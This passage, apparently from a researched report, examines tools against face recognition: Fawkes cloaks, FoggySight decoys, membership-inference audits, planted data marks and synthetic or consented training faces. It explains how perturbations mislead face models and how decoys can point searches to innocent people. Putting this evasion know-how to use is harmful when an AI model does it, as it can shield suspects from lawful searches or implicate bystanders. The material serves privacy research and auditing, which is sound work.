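The protection also depends on how the system names a face. A trained last layer draws fairly simple borders around whole groups of pictures, so many cloaked pictures can outweigh a few clean ones. A search for the nearest picture does not average pictures in this way. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found the trained layer easier to mislead even when all of a person's pictures were cloaked, with error rates of at least 93%, compared with 73% to 77% for the nearest-picture search. Most operators use the nearest-picture search, so the result with a single clean picture is the better guide to a company like Clearview.

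A decoy can also work against a nearest-picture search, but only if it is closer to the query than every clean picture. If one of Eve's altered pictures is at (0.98, 0.20), it is 0.11 from the street photograph, while the employer's portrait is 0.75 away, so the search picks Eve's picture. But if a second camera photographs Alice from another angle and the new picture is at (0.95, −0.31), Eve's picture is 0.51 away and the portrait only 0.14, so the system returns "Alice" again. To be safe, Alice needs decoys all around her clean pictures, which is more than one person can easily supply.

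### FoggySight and the number of volunteers

In FoggySight, other people supply the decoys. Volunteers, called protectors, alter their own photographs so that the embeddings fall near that of the real face of the person they want to protect. They post the altered photographs under their own names, and the search company scrapes them. A search for the protected person then returns many photographs of protectors, ranked above that person's own unaltered ones.

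To make a decoy, a protector's software solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ D\big(f(x+\delta),\,v\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

This is much like the search for a Fawkes cloak, except that *x* is the protector's photograph and the target *v* is a point chosen to hide Alice. *D* is the distance between embeddings, and ε limits the change to each colour value.

The choice of *v* made a large difference in tests on 19 people with 50 pictures each. When every protector aimed at the same photograph of the protected person, the nearest match was still one of that person's own pictures in 80% to 90% of searches. This fell to about 20% when each protector aimed at a randomly chosen photograph of the person. Aiming at the average of the person's embeddings was less effective at preventing their pictures from being the nearest match, but it left fewer of their pictures in the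 top 100 matches and worked with fewer decoys.

With random targets, a list of 100 matches always included at least one real picture of the person. The designers did not consider this a failure, because the list also included almost everyone else in the test. But the test had only 19 people, and an investigator who knew the suspect's approximate age or home town could quickly shorten such a list.

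The number of decoys needed depends mainly on whether the protectors have access to the company's model. With access, two to four decoys for every clean picture could give useful protection. The designers also give a more cautious minimum of five if the person is to be the nearest match in less than half of searches. Against Microsoft's face service, whose model they could not inspect, they needed 36 decoys per clean picture to bring correct identifications below 10%. The changes also had to be more than ten times as strong as those that worked with access to the model.

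The designers recommend that everyone who receives protection also provide it. If each participant had 20 clean pictures in the database, and each picture needed 36 altered ones as decoys, each participant would have to post 720 decoys. Recruiting more people would not reduce that number, because every new member would need decoys too. The designers suggest that a law requiring search companies to disclose their models would help by lowering the ratio to two to four decoys per picture, which is far more realistic.

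Protectors also take a risk. If Bob supplies most of Alice's decoys, a search for Alice will point to Bob, and he may suffer the harm intended for her. FoggySight therefore needs to spread each person's decoys over many protectors. Someone has to coordinate this, and volunteers may use outdated software or choose their own targets. The scheme also doesn't require Alice's consent, because protectors can scrape her public pictures, although scraping is what the scheme is meant to defend against.

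Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a company could get around cloaks and decoys more simply by matching new photographs only against pictures posted before the first cloaking tools came out. Clearview had collected billions of images by the time Fawkes came out. This method would not work for people who had no public pictures by then, including most of today's young children, so collective protection can help them more than it helps their parents.

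### Altering pictures at upload

In another version of FoggySight, a social media company would do the coordinating by altering pictures as users upload them, either for everyone or for those who opt in. Users would not have to find or trust one another, and the company could change the targets as needed. Pictures on other websites would remain unaltered. The designers proposed this version but did not try it on a real platform.

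Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention one commercial service, a protective filter that DoNotPay, a company with a legal chatbot, began to offer in 2021. The filter was a separate web service, so people had to choose to use it before they posted their photographs.

Platforms have mixed incentives to protect the photographs they host. Protection might reassure users and make the photographs less useful to outside scrapers. But the platform would have to pay for the computing, and any visible marks would appear on photographs of people who never asked for protection. Using decoys by default would also make the platform's own users turn up in searches for strangers.

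The platform would still receive the unaltered originals, so users would have no protection from the platform's own face recognition. A scraper could also open an account, upload ordinary pictures and use the altered versions to adapt its model, as it could with any public tool.

### Whether the tools give false security

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that cautious people lose privacy if they post more because they trust a tool. Unaltered photographs strengthen this argument because, even if the tool works on the new pictures, a searcher who finds someone through an unaltered portrait published by their employer can then look at everything else that person has posted under their name.

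The argument assumes that people trust the tools and use them. People have downloaded Fawkes nearly a million times, but according to *AuraMask*, few regularly use such tools on the pictures they share. One reason is that the tools visibly damage the pictures. Shan and colleagues described the changes as barely detectable, but they worked with small pictures. *Oriole* (2021) describes a test of Fawkes at its usual setting on 54 photographs of at least 3 million pixels each. In a sample picture of a boy, the cloak left wrinkles, shadows and purple spots on his face.

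The most relevant evidence on trust comes from Logas, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)*. They asked 15 people to bring photographs they had considered sharing but held back because of privacy concerns. Each participant applied Fawkes, LowKey, pixelation and emoji stickers to one of their own pictures.

Most participants disliked how the Fawkes and LowKey filters changed their faces. Some said that the filters made them look older or ill, and one compared the result to a zombie. Only one participant, a transgender woman who felt that the changes made her face look more feminine, reacted positively and wanted to use the filters again. Many also doubted that the filters could stop a computer from recognising them if their friends still could. People often did not want to share pictures with visible changes, but they were not convinced that a filter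 did anything if they could not see its effect.

These interviews suggest that false security may be less common than the critics fear, at least with the older tools. *Face-Off* (2020) suggests the opposite. In one of its studies, 100 online workers uploaded a picture of their choice and received a version altered at a randomly chosen strength. Among those classed as privacy-conscious, the strength had little effect on whether they were willing to upload the result. They may have accepted visible damage for the sake of protection, as someone who trusted the tool would.

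More attractive filters could increase the danger. In a survey of 630 people for *AuraMask*, participants rated a black-and-white filter as significantly more acceptable than either Fawkes or LowKey. But they saw a weaker version of the filter, trained against only one recognition model. That model matched fewer than 1% of the altered pictures to their originals, while two others still matched 99.6% and 87.4%. The stronger version protected people against all three models but could distort the nose or add ghostly shapes around the person. The test in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* found a limit to what people will accept, as no participant chose the methods that made the person look like somebody else.

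None of these studies measured whether having a protection tool leads people to post more pictures, so the claim that it does so for cautious people is plausible but untested. Testing it would require giving the tool to some people and not others, then comparing how many pictures each group posted.

The designers of AuraMask accept that a false sense of security is a risk, but argue that the critics expect too much. They see the filters as a form of resistance for people with far fewer resources than governments and companies. In their view, a filter can be worthwhile if it gains time, gives someone an innocent explanation for an altered picture or expresses a protest, as long as its users understand its limits.

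Their best example is an activist who posts under a pseudonym. An unfiltered portrait on an employer's website may reveal the activist's real name, but it does not lead a search to the pseudonymous account if every picture there has a filter. So the activist has to protect only the pictures on that account, which is much easier than protecting every picture online. The searcher can get around this by applying the same filter to an unfiltered photograph, because two pictures with the same filter match more easily.

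### The effect on lawful searches

Criminals can use these tools too. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that someone could use Fawkes to hide from police who rely on a service like Clearview. They argued that cloaks would mainly affect companies that build unauthorised systems from public pictures, and police and other agencies less, because those agencies have legal access to face images of their own.

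The FBI's access to driving licence photographs supports this reply, since cloaking a social media picture does not alter the one on a licence. The reply is weaker for a suspect who is not in any government database, because a scraped picture may then be the only lead. It also does not cover decoys well, because a successful decoy gives officers the name of someone who had nothing to do with the crime, whereas a cloak may cause a police search to find nobody.

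## Detecting use in training, and training without scraped faces

Besides altering photographs to prevent unauthorised training, people can try to prove afterwards that a company trained on their faces. Developers can also train on faces that they did not scrape. Neither alternative has to stop a network learning from a picture. The photo owner does most of the work in the first, and the model trainer does in the second.

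| Response | What the photo owner has to do | What the model trainer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable noise | Alter each picture before posting it | Nothing |
| Testing a model for traces of a person | Supply a few pictures, old or new | Let somebody query the model |
| Planting a mark and testing for it | Mark pictures before posting, and keep a record | Let somebody query the model |
| Training on invented faces | Nothing | Make or obtain a synthetic dataset |
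| Training on volunteers' faces | Nothing, unless she volunteers | Recruit people and pay them |

Noise is the only one of these that can affect a trainer who refuses to cooperate. The others work only if the trainer is willing or a court or regulator can compel them.

### Looking for the photograph itself

The most direct way to prove that a photograph was used in training is to find it in a dataset. Harvey's site, Exposing.ai, offered a tool that checked whether someone's Flickr pictures were in known face datasets. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the tool accepted only pictures that already had a public web address, which made it harder to learn about a stranger by uploading a picture of their face.

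A match of this kind is hard to dispute, but it requires a published dataset, and it does not show which companies trained on the picture. If a company keeps its dataset secret, the evidence has to come from the model.

### Membership inference on face models

Membership inference means testing whether a model behaves differently on data it was trained on. A feature extractor tends to give pictures of a person more similar embeddings if it was trained on that person. *FACE-AUDITOR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this tendency to test whether a model was trained on someone's face. The auditor chooses which pictures to submit and sees only the model's similarity scores, not its embeddings or internal workings. The test requires several photographs of the person, but they need not be the ones the company used.

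1. She takes a public face dataset and trains a stand-in for the company's model on some of the people in it, leaving the others out.
2. She submits further pictures of both groups to the stand-in and records the similarity scores between pictures of the same person.
3. She trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart by their scores.
4. She submits Alice's pictures to the company's model and gives the scores to the classifier, which answers "in the training set" or "not in it".

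The classifier also receives a measure of how similar the raw images look. Two photos from the same party score highly in almost any model, so a high score is more informative when the images look different.

The audit was most accurate, at 99%, on SiameseNet, which was the worst of the three tested designs at recognising people. Results for RelationNet, the best recogniser, are probably a better guide to how the audit would perform on a commercial product. On pictures from the UMDFaces dataset, the audit was right about RelationNet 84.7% of the time.

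Chen and colleagues report a false positive rate of 7.8% for this case, but they divided the false positives by all the people tested, half of whom were in the training set. The usual calculation divides by only the people outside the set, which gives 15.6%. The remaining errors imply that the test found about 85% of the people in the set.

These rates look respectable when half of the candidates really were in the training set. Suppose that 10,000 people take the test:

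| Really in the training set | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,250 | 780 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 1,404 | 38% |
| 100 | 85 | 1,544 | 5% |

**If one person in a hundred was in the set, about 19 out of 20 positive results are wrong.** One in a hundred may be too high for an ordinary person, since the 2 million people in WebFace42M are about one in 4,000 of the world's population. An actor or a journalist is much more likely to be in such a set, so a positive result for them is more likely to be correct.

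Real systems would also be harder to test than the RelationNet model, which had trained on only 80 people. The signal weakens as the training set grows. With 100,000 people, Öztürk and Marcel ranked a person in the training set above an outsider only 68% to 80% of the time, even when they combined four measures.

The auditor also has to guess the model's design. When Chen and colleagues used RelationNet as the stand-in for another design, ProtoNet, accuracy was between 50% and 51% on all four of their datasets, no better than chance. Using ProtoNet as the stand-in for RelationNet worked better.

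### When the model knows names

Some general image models learn from captioned pictures, so they can connect a face with a name. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022), the auditor gives the model up to 30 photographs of a person and has it pick from 1,000 names, using 21 differently worded captions. If the model picks the right name for most of the photographs with at least one wording, the auditor concludes that the person was in the training data.

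For models trained on 75 captioned pictures of each person, the test found over 95% of the people in the training data and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the others. If one in a hundred of the people tested were in the training data, about a third of the positive results would be correct. On one model trained with only one picture of each person, the test found 24.9% of those people.

Hintersdorf and colleagues also report no false positives for models trained on 400 million pictures, but they had only eight people outside that dataset to test. A method that wrongly flagged 30% of outsiders would have a 6% chance of flagging none of the eight. The test is also unsuitable for an ordinary face extractor, which outputs embeddings and does not link faces to names.

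### Planting a mark in advance

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) raises a more basic objection. Measuring how often a test accuses an innocent company requires knowing how the company's model would have scored Alice's pictures if it had not trained on them, and nobody has that model. One remedy in the paper is to make a random choice before posting anything.

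Suppose Alice's software creates 1,000 faint patterns, adds one, chosen at random, to her pictures and keeps the other 999 private. She later measures how strongly the company's model responds to each pattern. If the model never trained on her pictures, the pattern she posted has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the strongest response. If 9,900 people outside the training set did the same, about ten would get a false positive, compared with 1,544 in the last row of the table.

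Marks of this kind, like unlearnable noise, work because networks readily learn false cues. But a mark only has to leave a trace in the model, so the network can still learn the face. *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (2022) proposes marks that ordinary users could add to photographs on a social website. *HoneyImage* (2025) is meant for organisations, which would plant a few altered pictures in a private dataset and later query a suspect model with them.

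The main difficulty for an individual is marking enough pictures. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) could detect their marks when 1% of a model's training pictures had them, with less than a one in 10,000 probability that the result was chance. They tested this on ImageNet's pictures of objects. For the MegaFace training set, 1% would be about 47,500 pictures. A photo agency might own that many, but Alice does not.

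*Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) tested another marking method on pictures of 100 kinds of objects. The method detected every case when 1% of the pictures were marked. When 0.1% were marked, it detected only 20% of cases, or 5% if the model gave only its final answer. The paper also presents its own tool, MembershipTracker, for people with little data, but it does not yet work on large general-purpose models.

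Marks also have to survive cropping, compression and deliberate cleaning, and Alice cannot add them to pictures that a company has already copied. *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022) found that radioactive marks could survive when someone copied a trained model by querying it, which would help to trace models that pass from one developer to another. According to the paper, the marks still need testing against a trainer who has a reason to remove them.

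### Using the result as evidence

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that people could use such tests in court. A company could challenge the results on several grounds besides the false positive rate. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can forge a training log that produces the same model without the disputed picture. A judge could demand records made at the time of training, but the company may not have kept them.

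*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) argues that the tests tend to detect a group of similar pictures in the training data rather than one exact picture. This is less of a problem for faces, because the group may consist of one person's photographs, and Alice mainly wants to know whether the company used any of hers. If she has a twin, the company could still claim that a positive result came from the twin's photographs.

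A test on ordinary photographs therefore seems more useful for starting an investigation than for proving a case. A regulator with the power to inspect the company could search the training set directly. If the company had deleted the set, the regulator could examine the model's internals instead. Öztürk and Marcel describe a test called MINT that does this and can tell, with up to 90% accuracy, whether a model was trained on a particular picture.

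A random mark would be stronger evidence, especially if Alice had given the list of patterns to someone trustworthy before posting. Proving use could have consequences, since the FTC has ordered companies to delete models. But it would not prove that the use was unlawful. Vance and Janecyk lost their case even though they could show that Microsoft had downloaded their photographs.

### Training on invented faces

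A developer can avoid many of these disputes by training on generated images of people who do not exist. A useful synthetic dataset needs many invented people and many pictures of each. The pictures of one person have to vary in pose, lighting and expression, or the network learns little from matching them. If they vary too much, some start to look like other people in the dataset.

Microsoft's DigiFace-1M contains over a million face images rendered with computer graphics. Most newer synthetic datasets come from image generators, which learn from real photographs.

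The early results were poor. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), models trained on SynFace, a generated set from 2021, averaged 74.75% in tests of whether two pictures show the same person, compared with 94.79% for training on the real photographs in CASIA-WebFace. That gap has since closed, at least on the usual tests. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on four newer sets (MorphFace, CemiFace, Vec2Face and VariFace) match, and sometimes beat, those trained on real faces.

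CASIA-WebFace is a modest standard, however, because it has only half a million pictures. Dai and colleagues cite results on the WebFace260M team's own test, with the threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons. A model trained on MS1MV2, which has 5.8 million pictures, missed 9.88% of true matches, while one trained on WebFace42M, which has 42 million, missed 2.98%. A company that wants the highest accuracy may therefore still have a reason to scrape faces.

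Some tests also favour real training data, because some of the people in the test images appear in the training set too. Dai and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the people in IJB-C, a common test set, are also in WebFace42M, although its makers had tried to remove them. A model trained on images of invented people should not have this advantage, unless the image generator had learned from pictures of the same people.

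Developers still test nearly all of these models on real faces, many of them scraped. To see whether synthetic pictures could replace them, Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran 24 models on 12 synthetic sets and seven real ones. They compared the models' rankings on synthetic and real faces, using a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). The synthetic sets MorphFace and Vec2Face averaged 0.87. ControlFace10k, which its makers had designed for testing, averaged −0.52, so models that did better on real faces tended to do worse on it. Agreement for the two best sets fell to 0.79 and 0.77 when the threshold allowed no false matches, and strict thresholds matter most for police searches.

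### Whether the generator needed consent

If a generator learned from scraped photographs, the consent problem still arises, but at an earlier step, because somebody copied the pictures without asking and used them indirectly to build face recognition. A generated face can also resemble a real one too closely. Hintersdorf and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attacker could work out from a generator's faces whether a particular person had been in its training data.

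If developers share synthetic faces instead of copies of MS-Celeb-1M, fewer strangers receive the original photographs. But this helps the people in those photographs only if developers stop distributing the originals.

*Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review that favours synthetic training data, calls for generators trained only on pictures people agreed to provide, and for research into methods that use no real faces at any stage. Computer graphics come closer to these goals than most generators do, because a graphics team can build face models from scans of a few hundred volunteers.

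### Paying people for their pictures

Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), the best-known recent collection made with consent, in November 2025. It has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions. The participants received information about the project and its risks before they agreed, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that Sony paid them, and EMARKETER's *Sony AI launches consent-based data set to expose algorithmic bias* reports that they can have their pictures removed on request.

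**FHIBE is for testing models, not for training them.** Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) gives the dataset's purpose as evaluating fairness and robustness. With about five pictures per person, it would be far too small to train a competitive extractor. The right to withdraw is more meaningful for a test set, because future tests can leave out a deleted picture, whereas deleting a training picture would not remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

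FHIBE's initial collection cost more than $750,000, according to AllMind AI, a news-summary site. That is roughly $380 per person or $73 per picture. A consented set the size of CASIA-WebFace would cost about $4 million at the same price per person, or $36 million at the same price per picture. The cost could be lower, since FHIBE covers many countries and was not designed to be cheap. Most university groups could not afford this, though a large company could.

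### Scraped databases remain searchable

Even if Clearview replaced its extractor with one trained only on synthetic faces or photos of paid volunteers, and recomputed its embeddings from the stored photographs, the portrait from Alice's employer would still be in the database under her name. A street photograph of her could still match it.

The company's system can match Alice's face correctly without having been trained on her pictures, so a negative membership test does not show that she is missing from the database. To find out whether she is in it, she would need to ask the company for the data it holds on her, as the GDPR allows, or have someone with access search for her face.
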